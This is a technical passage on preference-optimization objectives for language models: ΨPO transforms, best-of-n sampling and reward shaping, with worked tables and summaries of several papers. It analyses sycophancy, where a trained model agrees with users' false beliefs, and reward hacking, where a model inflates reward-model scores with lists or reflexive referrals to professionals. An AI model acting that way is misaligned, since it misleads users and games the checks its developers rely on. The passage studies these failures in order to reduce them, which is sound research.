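The effect that Azar and colleagues describe does exist in the ΨPO objective with the logit, but y1's win over y2 has to be a little more lopsided. Let p be the probability that y1 beats y2 and leave the other preferences alone. The average log-odds of y1 and y4 are

( logit(p) − 2 log 3 ) / 4 and ( 3 log 3 ) / 4

The two are equal when logit(p) = 5 log 3 = log 243, so p = 243/244, or about 0.9959. Above that value, the logit objective picks y1.

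| p(y1 ≻ y2) | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-odds, y1 | 0.60 | 1.18 | ∞ |
| Average log-odds, y4 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Average win rate, y1 | 0.498 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average win rate, y4 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Fitted lead of y4 over y1 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

At p = 0.999 and τ = 0.1, the logit objective gives y1 a probability of 97 percent, even though three quarters of raters prefer y4 to y1 and three quarters prefer y3 to y1. The identity objective and the Bradley–Terry fit pick y4 for every p. y1's average win rate cannot exceed 0.5, even at p = 1. The fitted gap between y1 and y2 also stays finite at p = 1. Because y2 still sometimes beats y3 and y3 sometimes beats y1, an infinite gap would make the fit to those comparisons infinitely bad.

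In a population of 1,000 raters, p would move from 0.99 past the threshold if about six people changed their minds about y1 and y2. An estimate of p from labels can cross it even more easily. If the true p is 0.99 and a developer collects 100 labels on that pair, with all other probabilities known exactly, there is a 37 percent chance that all 100 labels favor y1. The estimated log-odds are then infinite, and the logit objective switches to y1. A single dissenting label would be enough to keep it on y4.

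Changing the comparison distribution can cause the same switch. Suppose p stays at 0.99 and y2's share of μ grows, while the other three responses split the rest equally. The logit objective switches to y1 once y2's share exceeds 30 percent, because y1 beats y2 so heavily. The identity objective and the fit switch to y1 only above 58 percent. Between 30 and 58 percent, the logit objective picks a different response from the other two, even though raters' preferences haven't changed.

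### Opposite signs in a model of sycophancy

The average log-odds and the fit can also reward different kinds of behavior. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user states a false belief. Some responses agree with the user and others correct the mistake. Training with a weak reward signal, or equivalently a large τ, makes agreement more common if the agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than the correcting ones under the base policy (πref here).

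Shapira and colleagues wanted to predict the sign of that reward gap from the raters' preferences. Their statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, with both drawn from the base policy. When μ is the base policy, the statistic equals the difference between the two groups' means of each response's average log-odds, because log-odds between responses of the same kind cancel out. ΨPO with the logit would therefore act on this difference. If Bradley–Terry holds, it equals the gap in fitted rewards.

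Their counterexample shows that the signs can differ when the Bradley–Terry model fails. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. The base policy gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Raters prefer a to b with probability 0.491 and c to d with probability 0.056. This table gives the preference probabilities for pairs with one response of each kind.

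| Agreeing response | Beats c | Beats d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.414 | 0.126 |
| b | 0.356 | 0.980 |

The agreeing response loses three of these four comparisons, but in the fourth, b beats d almost every time. That pair makes up 21 percent of the mixed comparisons and contributes 0.81 to the statistic, while the other three together contribute −0.49. The statistic is 0.316, which suggests a bias towards agreement. But the fitted rewards are on average 0.066 lower for agreeing responses than for correcting ones.

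The base policy agrees with the user 60 percent of the time. At τ = 1, the exact policy for ΨPO with the logit agrees 66 percent of the time, while those for RLHF and DPO agree 58 percent of the time. ΨPO with the identity also gives 58 percent at τ = 0.25, as expected from the link between the fit and win rates. Agreeing responses win 48.4 percent of the mixed comparisons.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the statistic still correctly predicts the sign of the fitted reward gap when the statistic is large enough relative to the fit's errors. Suppose all true and fitted mixed probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and let ε be the fit's average error on mixed pairs. The fitted reward gap is then at least the statistic minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). This bound is weak when any preference is close to certain. In the counterexample, δ is 0.02, so a statistic of 0.316 would guarantee a positive gap only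 if the fit's average error were below 0.6 percentage points. The actual error is about 17 points.

Even when Bradley–Terry holds, win rates and log-odds can rank groups of responses differently, although they rank individual responses the same way. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing responses beat every correcting response with probability 0.6, and the remaining 10 percent do so with probability 0.02. Agreeing responses then win 54 percent of comparisons with correcting ones, but their mean reward is 0.02 lower because the large reward deficit of the 10 percent outweighs the small advantage of the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing responses can win an arbitrarily large share of these comparisons and still have a lower mean reward.

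They also scored agreeing and correcting answers with public reward models, and the mean reward was higher for the agreeing answers on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. These measurements cover only fitted rewards. Measuring how often the raters' log-odds favor the opposite answer would require many labels on each pair.

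## Best-of-n sampling: the logarithm applied to a response's win rate

Best-of-n sampling improves a language model's responses without training the model, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and returning the one with the highest reward. Although the procedure involves no Ψ or τ, its output distribution is the exact solution of a KL-penalized objective that scores each response by the logarithm of its average win rate. ΨPO instead applies Ψ to each preference probability before averaging over opponents.

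### The distribution of the best response

Suppose the reward is continuous, so two responses never tie. Let F(y) be the share of the reference policy's responses with a lower reward than y. F(y) is the average win rate of y when μ is the reference policy and raters always prefer the response with the higher reward. If y is drawn from the reference policy, F(y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the responses fall in each tenth of the ranking.

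A draw y wins if the other n−1 draws all have a lower reward, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). Any of the n draws can be the winner, so the density of the returned response is

π_n(y) = πref(y) · n · F(y)^(n−1) = πref(y) · n · exp( (n−1) · log F(y) )

The best-of-n distribution is the closed-form solution π∗(y) ∝ πref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) with g(y) = log F(y) and τ = 1/(n−1), where F(y) is the win rate of response y. Best-of-2 corresponds to τ = 1 and best-of-11 to τ = 0.1, so drawing more responses has the same effect as weakening the KL penalty.

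Since F is uniform under the reference policy, it has density n·u^(n−1) under best-of-n. Its mean, n/(n+1), is the win rate of best-of-n against a single reference response. The KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n−1)/n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) points out that this formula is only an upper bound for real language models, because their responses are discrete and can repeat among the n draws. With a uniform reference over the earlier responses U, V and W, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.555, while the formula gives 0.636. The difference is small when every response is very unlikely, as long responses usually are.

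### Transforming before or after averaging

With a deterministic reward, every preference probability is 0 or 1. If the logarithm goes inside the average, as in ΨPO, the score of a response is

F(y) · log 1 + (1 − F(y)) · log 0

which is minus infinity for any response that ever loses. Under a continuous reward almost every response loses to something, so the objective cannot tell them apart. Taking the logarithm after averaging gives log F(y), which is finite for every response that ever wins.

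Other transformations inside the average also fail to reproduce best-of-n. When the reward decides every comparison, any Ψ that is finite at 0 and 1 gives a score of Ψ(0) + (Ψ(1) − Ψ(0))·F(y), by the same algebra that reduced single labels to the identity. The logit is minus infinity at 0 and plus infinity at 1, so its average is undefined for most responses. ΨPO can therefore produce only the identity's solution in this setting, and no choice of Ψ reproduces best-of-n.

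When raters disagree, scores can be finite whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging, and developers have trained models with the logarithm inside the average. But the order affects which responses score well. Suppose μ puts equal weight on two opponents. One response beats each of them with probability 0.5, while another beats the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1. Both have an average win rate of 0.5, so any transformation applied after averaging scores them equally. Taking the logarithm inside the average gives them scores of −0.69 and −1.20, because the logarithm falls more between 0.5 and 0.1 than it rises between 0.5 and 0.9.

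A strictly increasing transformation applied after averaging keeps responses ranked by average win rate and changes only the gaps between them. The earlier responses C and D tied when the logit was applied before averaging. Applying it to their average win rates of 0.747 and 0.795 instead gives 1.08 and 1.36, so D ranks higher. In the four-response cycle, applying the logit after averaging could not have caused the switch from y4 to y1, because y1's average win rate never exceeds 0.5.

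Zhang and Ranganath justify transforming each win probability before averaging by requiring that a model's value against a mixture of opponents equal the average of its values against each. The logarithm of the average win rate fails this condition. Under it, the response that wins with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 scores −0.11 against the first opponent alone and −2.30 against the second, an average of −1.20, but it scores −0.69 against an even mixture of the two. They argue that a measure that fails the condition no longer compares the model with the opponents the developer chose.

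Their condition assumes that a response meets one opponent at a time, so that the results can be added up. In best-of-n, a response must beat n−1 opponents at once, and its chance of doing so is a power of F(y), which is not an average over single opponents. The argument also concerns model evaluation, so a developer can accept it and measure success by the plain win rate while still using log F(y) as the training score.

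Zhang and Ranganath analyze fine-tuning on the preferred response from each pair of reference responses. The target policy is proportional to πref(y) times the average win rate of y, which is the solution at τ = 1 when the logarithm is taken after averaging. They prove that this policy's win rate against the reference is 0.5 plus twice the variance of the average win rate. With a continuous deterministic reward, that variance is 1/12, so the win rate is 2/3, the same as for best-of-2. If raters are indifferent between all responses, the variance is zero and the win rate stays at 0.5.

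### The logarithm and the identity at equal KL

The identity's solution, πref(y) · exp(F(y)/τ) after normalization, maximizes the win rate minus τ times the KL divergence. No policy with the same KL divergence can therefore have a higher win rate against the reference. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, proved this and derived exact formulas. With c = 1/τ, the identity's win rate is

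w = 1/(1 − exp(−c)) − 1/c

and its KL divergence is c·w − log((exp(c) − 1)/c). Setting the KL divergence equal to that of best-of-n gives the following comparison.

| n | KL divergence | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 0.889 | 0.890 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The largest gap in win rate, at n = 2, is just under one percentage point, which is why Gui and colleagues call best-of-n "essentially optimal". With the identity as Ψ, matching the KL divergence of best-of-n takes a regularization strength τ of about 1/(n+1). At n = 4, τ is therefore about 0.20 for the identity, compared with 0.33 for the logarithm.

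Two policies with nearly equal win rates can differ in how often they give a very bad response. The logarithm is steep near zero, so it suppresses the lowest-ranked responses much more strongly than the identity does. Best-of-4 returns a response from the worst tenth of the reference policy's output once in 10,000 times, because all four draws would have to come from that tenth. The policy learned with the identity at the same KL divergence returns one about once in 210 times. But it returns a response from the best tenth 39 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for best-of-4.

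### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Best-of-n costs n generations for every response the user sees, so several groups have trained models to imitate it. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, train a policy to match the best-of-n distribution. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* minimizes the divergence KL(π ‖ π_n). Substituting the density of π_n gives

KL(π ‖ π_n) = KL(π ‖ πref) − (n−1) · E[ log F(y) ] − log n

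Minimizing this is the same as maximizing the average of log F(y) with a KL penalty of strength 1/(n−1), so the method directly optimizes the transformed objective.

Gui and colleagues instead combined two losses in a method they call BoNBoN. For each prompt, they drew eight responses and kept the best and the worst. The first loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. The second is the IPO loss on the pair, with its target gap set to the average gap that the best-of-n policy would have, (n−1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), which is 18.15 for n = 8.

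The second loss matches the best-of-n policy only on average, although Gui and colleagues present that policy as the minimizer of both losses. The log-ratio gap between the best and worst response varies from one set of eight to the next, so the exact best-of-8 policy has an expected squared error of about 74. A cruder policy can reduce this error to about 2.6 by giving every response in the top half the same log-ratio and every response in the bottom half a log-ratio 18.15 lower. It misses the target only when all eight draws come from the same half. However, it wins only 75 percent of comparisons with the reference, while best-of-8 wins 89 percent. The fine-tuning loss, whose minimizer is the best-of-n policy, is therefore needed for more than preventing the winner's probability from falling.

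Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a dialogue dataset and a dataset of Reddit summaries. Among dialogue models that beat the reference about 85 percent of the time, BoNBoN changed response length little, while DPO and IPO gave responses nearly twice as long. The DPO and IPO models trained on the same best and worst responses as BoNBoN also did worse than it did. The same reward model labeled the training data and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well each method learned that reward model's ranking, with no check against human raters.

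### Choosing the transformation to suit how the model is used

A developer who already has F(y) can train with the score Φ(F(y)) for any increasing function Φ. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) choose Φ according to how the trained model will be used. If the deployed system draws N responses and keeps the best, the relevant measure is how often the best of N from the trained model beats the best of N from the reference. They also consider an attacker who tries N times and keeps the most harmful response, in which case the worst of N matters.

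They prove that, for any such procedure, some reward function makes ordinary KL-penalized training optimal. For best-of-N, let G(u) be the share of the trained policy's responses that rank at or below u in the reference order. The optimal transformation then has the slope

Φ′(u) = N² · ( G(u) · u )^(N−1)

A small improvement at rank u affects the outcome only if the other N−1 draws from the trained policy and N−1 of the reference's draws all rank below u. With N = 1 the slope is constant, which gives the identity and therefore the IPO objective. With larger N the slope is nearly zero over most of the range and steep near the top. Since G depends on the policy that Φ produces, Balashankar and colleagues solve for the two together iteratively. In practice they recommend simpler functions, exp(t·u) for best-of-N and −exp(−t·u) for worst-of-N, with t > 0.

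Their formulas give the win rates below when each transformation has the same KL divergence as best-of-4, 0.636.

| Transformation of u = F(y) | One response | Best of 4 | Worst of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log u | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.953 |
| u | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.921 |
| exp(10u) | 0.740 | 0.896 | 0.705 |
| −exp(−10u) | 0.773 | 0.724 | 0.970 |

The logarithm scores 80 percent for best of 4 because the best of four responses from a best-of-4 policy is the best of 16 from the reference, which beats the best of four from the reference 16/20 of the time. The function exp(10u) raises this to 90 percent by concentrating on the very top of the ranking, but it does little about poor responses, so it is the worst choice against an attacker. The logarithm beats the identity in the worst-of-4 column because it suppresses the lowest ranks more strongly. The choice between the logarithm and the identity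 hardly matters if users see one response and raters compare win rates, but it matters more if someone samples repeatedly.

To apply this to a language model, Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference responses for each training prompt and estimated F(y) as the share that y beats. They then transformed the estimate and trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A typical reward model's raw rewards were far from proportional to these ranks, and how far varied between prompts. Replacing rewards with ranks therefore changes both the gaps between responses to the same prompt and how strongly different prompts affect training.

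The experiments used PaLM-2 models, with a larger model as the judge, which agreed with human labels only about 77 percent of the time. Compared with the best of several earlier methods, exp(10u) raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3 percent on helpfulness and up to 8 percent on summaries. Using −exp(−10u) raised the worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness by up to 5 percent. For plain win rates on helpfulness and harmlessness, the identity applied to F did better than IPO and two methods that imitate best-of-n, and it did about as well as they did on summaries. The exact solutions of those three methods are optimal or nearly optimal for plain win rate, so the advantage must come from estimation and training.

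### Quantile rewards and a known normalizing constant

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use F(y) to solve a different problem. For an ordinary reward, the normalizing constant Z of the closed-form policy is a sum over all possible responses, which IPO and DPO avoid by comparing two responses. If the score is a function f of F(y), no comparison is necessary, because F is uniform under the reference and

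Z = ∫₀¹ exp( f(u)/τ ) du

The integral is the same for every prompt. The identity gives Z = τ(exp(1/τ) − 1) and the logarithm gives Z = τ/(τ+1), which is 1/n when τ = 1/(n−1). The method, QRPO, then trains on single responses by minimizing

( f(F(y)) − τ log Z − τ log( π(y)/πref(y) ) )²

Each response now has its own target probability, so the winner's and loser's probabilities are not free to rise or fall together, as they are under the IPO loss. A response's probability should rise only if f(F(y)) exceeds τ log Z. At τ = 0.1, this condition holds for the top 23 percent of reference responses with the identity and the top 21 percent with the logarithm.

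Matrenok and colleagues prove that when τ is small enough, all smooth increasing functions with a finite value and a positive slope at u = 1 lead to the same policy, after τ is rescaled by that slope. With a weak penalty, the policy uses only responses very near the top, where any such function is almost a straight line. Extending this to the logarithm, they treat the identity at strength τ as an approximation to best-of-n with n = 1/τ + 1. The approximation is still loose at τ = 0.1, where the identity has a win rate of 0.900 and a KL divergence of 1.30, while best-of-11 has 0.917 and 1.49. Best-of-9 is much closer, at 0.900 and 1.31.

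In preliminary tests, the logarithm did slightly worse than the identity, which Matrenok and colleagues attribute to how training proceeds. Estimation error may also have contributed. They estimated F(y) from 1 to 20 reference responses, and a response that beats none of them has an estimated F of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. With a single reference response, the estimate is always 0 or 1, so applying any finite f to it gives, on average, a linear function of the true F, as with single labels.

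The main experiments used the identity, with 225 models trained by each of four methods. On AlpacaEval 2, the best 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with QRPO on the Magpie-Air dataset had a length-controlled win rate of 50.6 percent, against 47.7 for DPO and 49.2 for SimPO. With UltraFeedback, the scores were 49.8 for QRPO, 39.4 for DPO and 47.0 for SimPO. With Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, all three methods scored 38.8. On LeetCode programming problems, QRPO raised the share of tests passed from 20.9 to 32.7 percent, and DPO raised it to 30.2.

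We can infer little about the shape of f from these scores, because QRPO also differs from DPO in its loss and in the information it receives. The best chat results came at τ = 0.0003, where the exact solution raises the probability of only the top 0.24 percent of reference responses. Those models used only one or three reference responses, too few to identify that group. Matrenok and colleagues say that training with such a small τ relies on the model generalizing from responses it learns to avoid, and they consider it risky for models that must do many tasks.

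### Win rate, expected reward and errors in the reward model

Ranking responses discards the size of the reward differences between them. Gui and colleagues defend this for preference data because, without an assumed model such as Bradley–Terry, such data determine a reward only up to an increasing transformation. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, object that an unacceptable response can still have a high win rate. For example, a reply that opens with a refusal and then gives dangerous instructions may beat one that gives them immediately, though neither is safe.

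They therefore ask how much expected reward a given KL divergence can buy. The answer for the optimal policy π∗ is

E over π∗ of r − E over πref of r = τ · ( KL(π∗ ‖ πref) + KL(πref ‖ π∗) )

which they show how to estimate from reference responses alone. The optimal policy here uses the reward itself, so best-of-n no longer has the right shape. If rewards are normally distributed, a KL divergence of 0.636 can raise the mean reward by at most 1.13 standard deviations, and best-of-4 raises it by 1.03. In their experiments on safety and summarization, best-of-n stayed close to the limit, while DPO, PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell well short. A trained model's distance from the best achievable result was thus much larger than the loss from using the logarithm of the rank in place of the reward.

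All of these comparisons treat the reward model as correct. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) studies what happens when it is wrong about some pairs. Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, assuming the reward model has a small squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the reward model misorders two reference responses, a rate that stays the same under any increasing transformation of the rewards. They prove that, under this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate guarantee, with as few samples as any method that selects among reference responses.

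A larger n magnifies rare errors in the reward model. Suppose the model ranks responses correctly except that it puts the worst 0.1 percent at the top, so it misorders only about 0.2 percent of pairs. Best-of-30 returns a bad response 3 percent of the time and has a true win rate of about 94 percent. Best-of-1,000 returns one 63 percent of the time, and its win rate falls to about 37 percent. Replacing the logarithm with the identity would not help, since a weak penalty also concentrates the policy on the top ranks.

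Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes the policy for making any response more than M times as likely as the reference does. In the example, a strict cap of M = 30 would limit bad responses to 3 percent of the output, no matter how many candidates the system drew. They prove that, with suitable regularization, the variant keeps the optimal guarantee and does not perform worse as n grows.

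## Training runs that change the transformation

Exact solutions describe the policy that perfect optimization would produce for each Ψ. In a training run, the rewards are noisy, the reward model makes mistakes, and training may stop far from the solution. Zhang and Ranganath compared the identity, logarithm and logit in 72 settings and found that none was best in all of them. Two other groups used the logarithm or the identity instead of the logit and got much better results than with the raw reward.

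### Three transformations in 72 settings

Zhang and Ranganath fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, the OpenAssistant conversations (OASST) and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH). Instead of human raters, they used an oracle, a judge model of the same size trained on human comparisons. The oracle relabeled the training data and scored the finished models, so the researchers knew the true preferences exactly.

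They then trained with PPO, using each transformation at τ = 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The preference probabilities came from the oracle, a second judge or a Bradley–Terry reward model. The second judge and the reward model had accuracies of 80 to 85 percent. The table gives the trained model's win rate over the starting model in four of the 24 combinations of dataset, preference source and τ.

| Dataset and preference source | τ | Identity | Logit | Logarithm |
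|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH, oracle | 0.1 | 68.4% | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| HH, second judge | 1 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 67.0% |
| OASST, Bradley–Terry | 0.1 | 54.3% | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| OASST, oracle | 1 | 52.3% | 46.2% | 60.1% |

The identity had the highest win rate in ten of the 24 combinations, the logit in nine and the logarithm in five. Zhang and Ranganath compared the win rates of each pair of transformations with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution, and found no significant difference (the smallest p-value was 0.54). But training loss was associated with win rate across the 72 settings (p = 0.00008). They conclude that success in optimizing the objective matters more than the choice of objective.

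### Pooling, scale and noise

The test of the transformations pools two datasets on which they ranked differently, which lets the differences cancel. On HH, the identity averaged 62.2 percent, the logit 57.0 and the logarithm 46.2. On OASST, the logarithm came first at 59.7 percent, followed by the identity at 57.1 and the logit at 56.2.

On HH the identity was also much more consistent. In its nine settings with τ at 0.1 or below, win rates ranged from 64.6 to 69.9 percent, while the logit's ranged from 42.0 to 70.5 and the logarithm's from 33.8 to 63.9. Three of the identity's nine entries are the same to the last digit, including the standard error, so the published table may contain a copying error. The identity was less consistent on OASST, where its nine win rates ranged from 52.0 to 66.7 percent.

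Using the same τ values for every transformation also confounds the transformation's shape with its scale. Matching the slopes at a preference probability of 0.5 would pair τ = 0.1 for the identity with τ = 0.4 for the logit, but Zhang and Ranganath did not try this pairing. The mismatch grows when one response is strongly preferred, and they made the oracle's preferences stronger by multiplying its log-odds by five. This turns a preference probability of 0.7 into 0.986 and one of 0.9 into 0.99998. The logit of 0.99998 is about 11, while the identity never exceeds 1.

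The identity is weak at τ = 1 partly because of its scale. If a judge decided every comparison by one fixed ranking, a formula that Gui and colleagues derived predicts that the identity's exact solution would beat the reference in 58 percent of comparisons at τ = 1, 90 percent at τ = 0.1 and 99 percent at τ = 0.01. The actual runs won 43 to 54 percent at τ = 1, and no identity run reached 70 percent at any τ. The oracle is less consistent than a fixed ranking, which probably lowers the achievable win rates somewhat, but the runs still seem to have ended far from the exact solutions. The table therefore compares training procedures more than target policies.

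Noise is a likely reason. To estimate the average over opponents, Zhang and Ranganath sampled a single opponent from the starting model for each response. This estimate is right on average but varies with the opponent sampled. One of their additional experiments suggests how much this can matter. With the logit and a Bradley–Terry reward model, the reward is r(y) − r(y'), and dropping the opponent's term r(y') leaves the optimal policy unchanged. On HH at τ = 0.001, dropping it raised the win rate from 51.8 to 70.5 percent. On OASST at τ = 0.1, dropping it lowered the win rate from 73.1 percent, which is higher than all 72 entries in the main table, to 66.7 percent.

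A change that does not affect the optimum can thus move the win rate by 19 points, slightly more than the gap between the identity and the logit in the table's first row. In the main comparison, only the logit with Bradley–Terry used this simplification.

The choice of Ψ may affect how well optimization goes. With the oracle's probabilities, the logit's win rate averaged 49.0 percent on HH and 48.4 percent on OASST, slightly worse than the starting model. With the Bradley–Terry reward model, it averaged 64.6 and 62.8 percent. The identity averaged between 61 and 63 percent on HH with all three preference sources. The oracle also judged the final responses, so the policy could not have gained reward by exploiting a difference between the training preferences and the judge. The logit probably did poorly because the sharpened log-odds produced a few enormous rewards that dominated the updates.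 If this explanation is right, Ψ influences the win rate through the training loss, so it still matters even though the loss is the better predictor.

The evaluation was small too, with only 100 test prompts behind each win rate. Zhang and Ranganath chose checkpoints by PPO's policy loss, not by win rate. A 2.8-billion-parameter model from 2023 is far smaller than the models developers train in 2026, so the results may not transfer to them.

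### Rewards measured against a reference response

The other two sets of experiments start from a Bradley–Terry reward model and compare each response with a reference response y_ref, whose reward is r_ref. Under Bradley–Terry, p(y ≻ y_ref) = σ(r − r_ref), so

logit p(y ≻ y_ref) = r − r_ref

log p(y ≻ y_ref) = log σ(r − r_ref)

p(y ≻ y_ref) = σ(r − r_ref)

The first line is the raw reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so subtracting it doesn't change the optimal policy. Training on the raw reward, the log-sigmoid or the sigmoid is therefore the same as choosing the logit, the logarithm or the identity, respectively, as Ψ, with a μ that always produces y_ref. Because every response is compared with y_ref alone, all three rank the responses to a prompt in the same order and differ only in the gaps between their values. If Bradley–Terry doesn't hold, the sigmoid still gives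 the reward model's estimate of the preference probability, but that estimate may be wrong.

The next table shows how much the training signal rises per extra point of reward, for a small improvement at different distances from the reference.

| Training signal | r − r_ref = −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward (logit) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid (logarithm) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
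| Sigmoid (identity) | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Both transformed signals flatten out for responses far better than the reference. Below the reference, the log-sigmoid is almost as steep as the raw reward, but the sigmoid flattens again, so improving a very bad response raises it only slightly.

### The log-sigmoid

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the logarithm from a definition of what training should achieve. They call a response good if a rater would prefer it to the reference response, and they want the trained model to sample from the reference policy's responses conditional on their being good. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

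π(y) ∝ πref(y) · p(y ≻ y_ref)

This is the KL-penalized solution with g(y) = log p(y ≻ y_ref) and τ = 1. Other values of τ raise the probability to the power 1/τ. At τ = 1/3, for example, the condition is that three independent raters all prefer y to the reference. The derivation does not show that the logarithm is best in general, because a different definition of the goal would lead to a different Ψ.

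Wang and colleagues' main practical argument concerns responses that are already good. Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.999. At τ = 1, the logit multiplies the policy's odds of producing the second rather than the first by about 10, while the logarithm multiplies them by only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart. If it cannot, noise in its estimates can shift the policy substantially under the logit.

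The experiments tested the transformation on PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google model, using reward models with 220 million parameters trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness, the reference was a variation on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, r_ref was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, so most of that model's responses fall below the reference, where the log-sigmoid is still steep.

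The models were trained with PPO at many regularization strengths and compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model, which avoids the problem of scale that affected the 72-setting comparison. The log-sigmoid gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held whether the judge was a larger PaLM-2 model or a separately trained reward model. The reward model used as a judge learned from the same preference data as the training reward, so it could share some of that reward's errors, but the PaLM-2 judge did not learn from that data.

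Part of the improvement came from less reward hacking, where training raises the reward model's score without really improving the responses. With the raw reward, the helpfulness model increasingly wrote answers as lists, and the harmlessness model kept telling users to consult a therapist, doctor or other professional. Both patterns were much rarer with the log-sigmoid. At similar KL divergence, the log-sigmoid also produced fewer responses with very high rewards and fewer with very low ones, which is consistent with the slopes in the table.

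The logarithm also helps when a developer wants a response to be good in two respects, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two judgments are independent, adding their log-probabilities gives the log-probability that the response is both more helpful and more harmless than its references. Suppose one response beats both references with probability 0.9, and another beats them with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Their log-odds have the same sum, so adding raw rewards treats the two responses as equally good. At τ = 1, adding the log-sigmoids of the rewards instead makes the balanced response 1.8 times as likely relative to the other.

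### The sigmoid

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Preference As Reward (PAR), which trains on the sigmoid of r − r_ref, averaged over several responses sampled from the reference policy. Under Bradley–Terry, this reward estimates the average win rate against the reference policy, so PAR is ΨPO with the identity as Ψ. Unlike IPO, PAR learns from new responses sampled during training.

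The first experiments used PPO on Gemma2-2B with about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. They compared PAR with seven other methods and with the raw reward. Three of the seven changed the reward model itself, for instance by averaging the weights of several reward models. The other four transformed its output. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

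| Method | Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PAR | Average of σ(r − r_ref) | 70.81% |
| Minmax | r rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 66.98% |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − r_ref), 85th-percentile reference | 47.56% |
| Raw reward | r | 0.10% |
| Meanstd | r rescaled by its running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip | r limited to one standard deviation from its running mean | 0.00% |

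Minmax won 67 percent of comparisons, while Meanstd and the raw reward won almost none. Most of this difference does not come from the shape of Ψ. At any moment in training, Minmax and Meanstd only shift the raw reward and divide it by a number, so under Bradley–Terry both still correspond to the logit.

The regularization strength probably explains much of this gap. Fu and colleagues list a single KL coefficient of 0.005 for these experiments. Dividing the reward rescales Ψ, which makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. If the rewards span 20 points, for example, Minmax divides them by 20 and acts like the raw reward with a coefficient of 0.1. Meanstd divides by the standard deviation, which is smaller than the range, so it leaves the penalty weaker than Minmax does. The sigmoid also strengthens the penalty. Its slope is at most a quarter of the raw reward's, so the coefficient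 acts at least four times as strongly.

When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient on the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1, reward hacking fell and the win rate rose. The resulting model reached about the same reward as PAR but won fewer comparisons, which is better evidence for the sigmoid's shape than the results in the table. In a longer, two-epoch run, PAR kept its win rate while Minmax's declined.

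Clip's failure shows that bounding the reward is not enough if the bounds can move. Its bounds follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's rewards, and training can keep pushing the policy toward higher scores. PAR compares each response with the fixed reference policy, so its upper bound always corresponds to beating that policy.

Later experiments used four base models, helpfulness dialogues and GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, training on the raw reward drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and also caused a collapse on Llama 3.1 8B, while PAR remained stable on both. Fu and colleagues also tried A2C and GRPO, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. The table gives approximate final win rates for three of these runs.

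| Base model | Algorithm | Raw reward | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | A2C | 40% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | 52% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 84% | 81% |

On Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, PAR only slowed the reward hacking. DPO did better than either, with about 74 percent. Two authors rated 200 comparisons from a PAR run and preferred the trained model 70.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5 percent. They did not repeat this check on a run with the raw reward.

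Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that PAR has little effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly helps by keeping the win rate high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. A developer who can measure the true win rate during training and stop in time would gain much less from changing Ψ.

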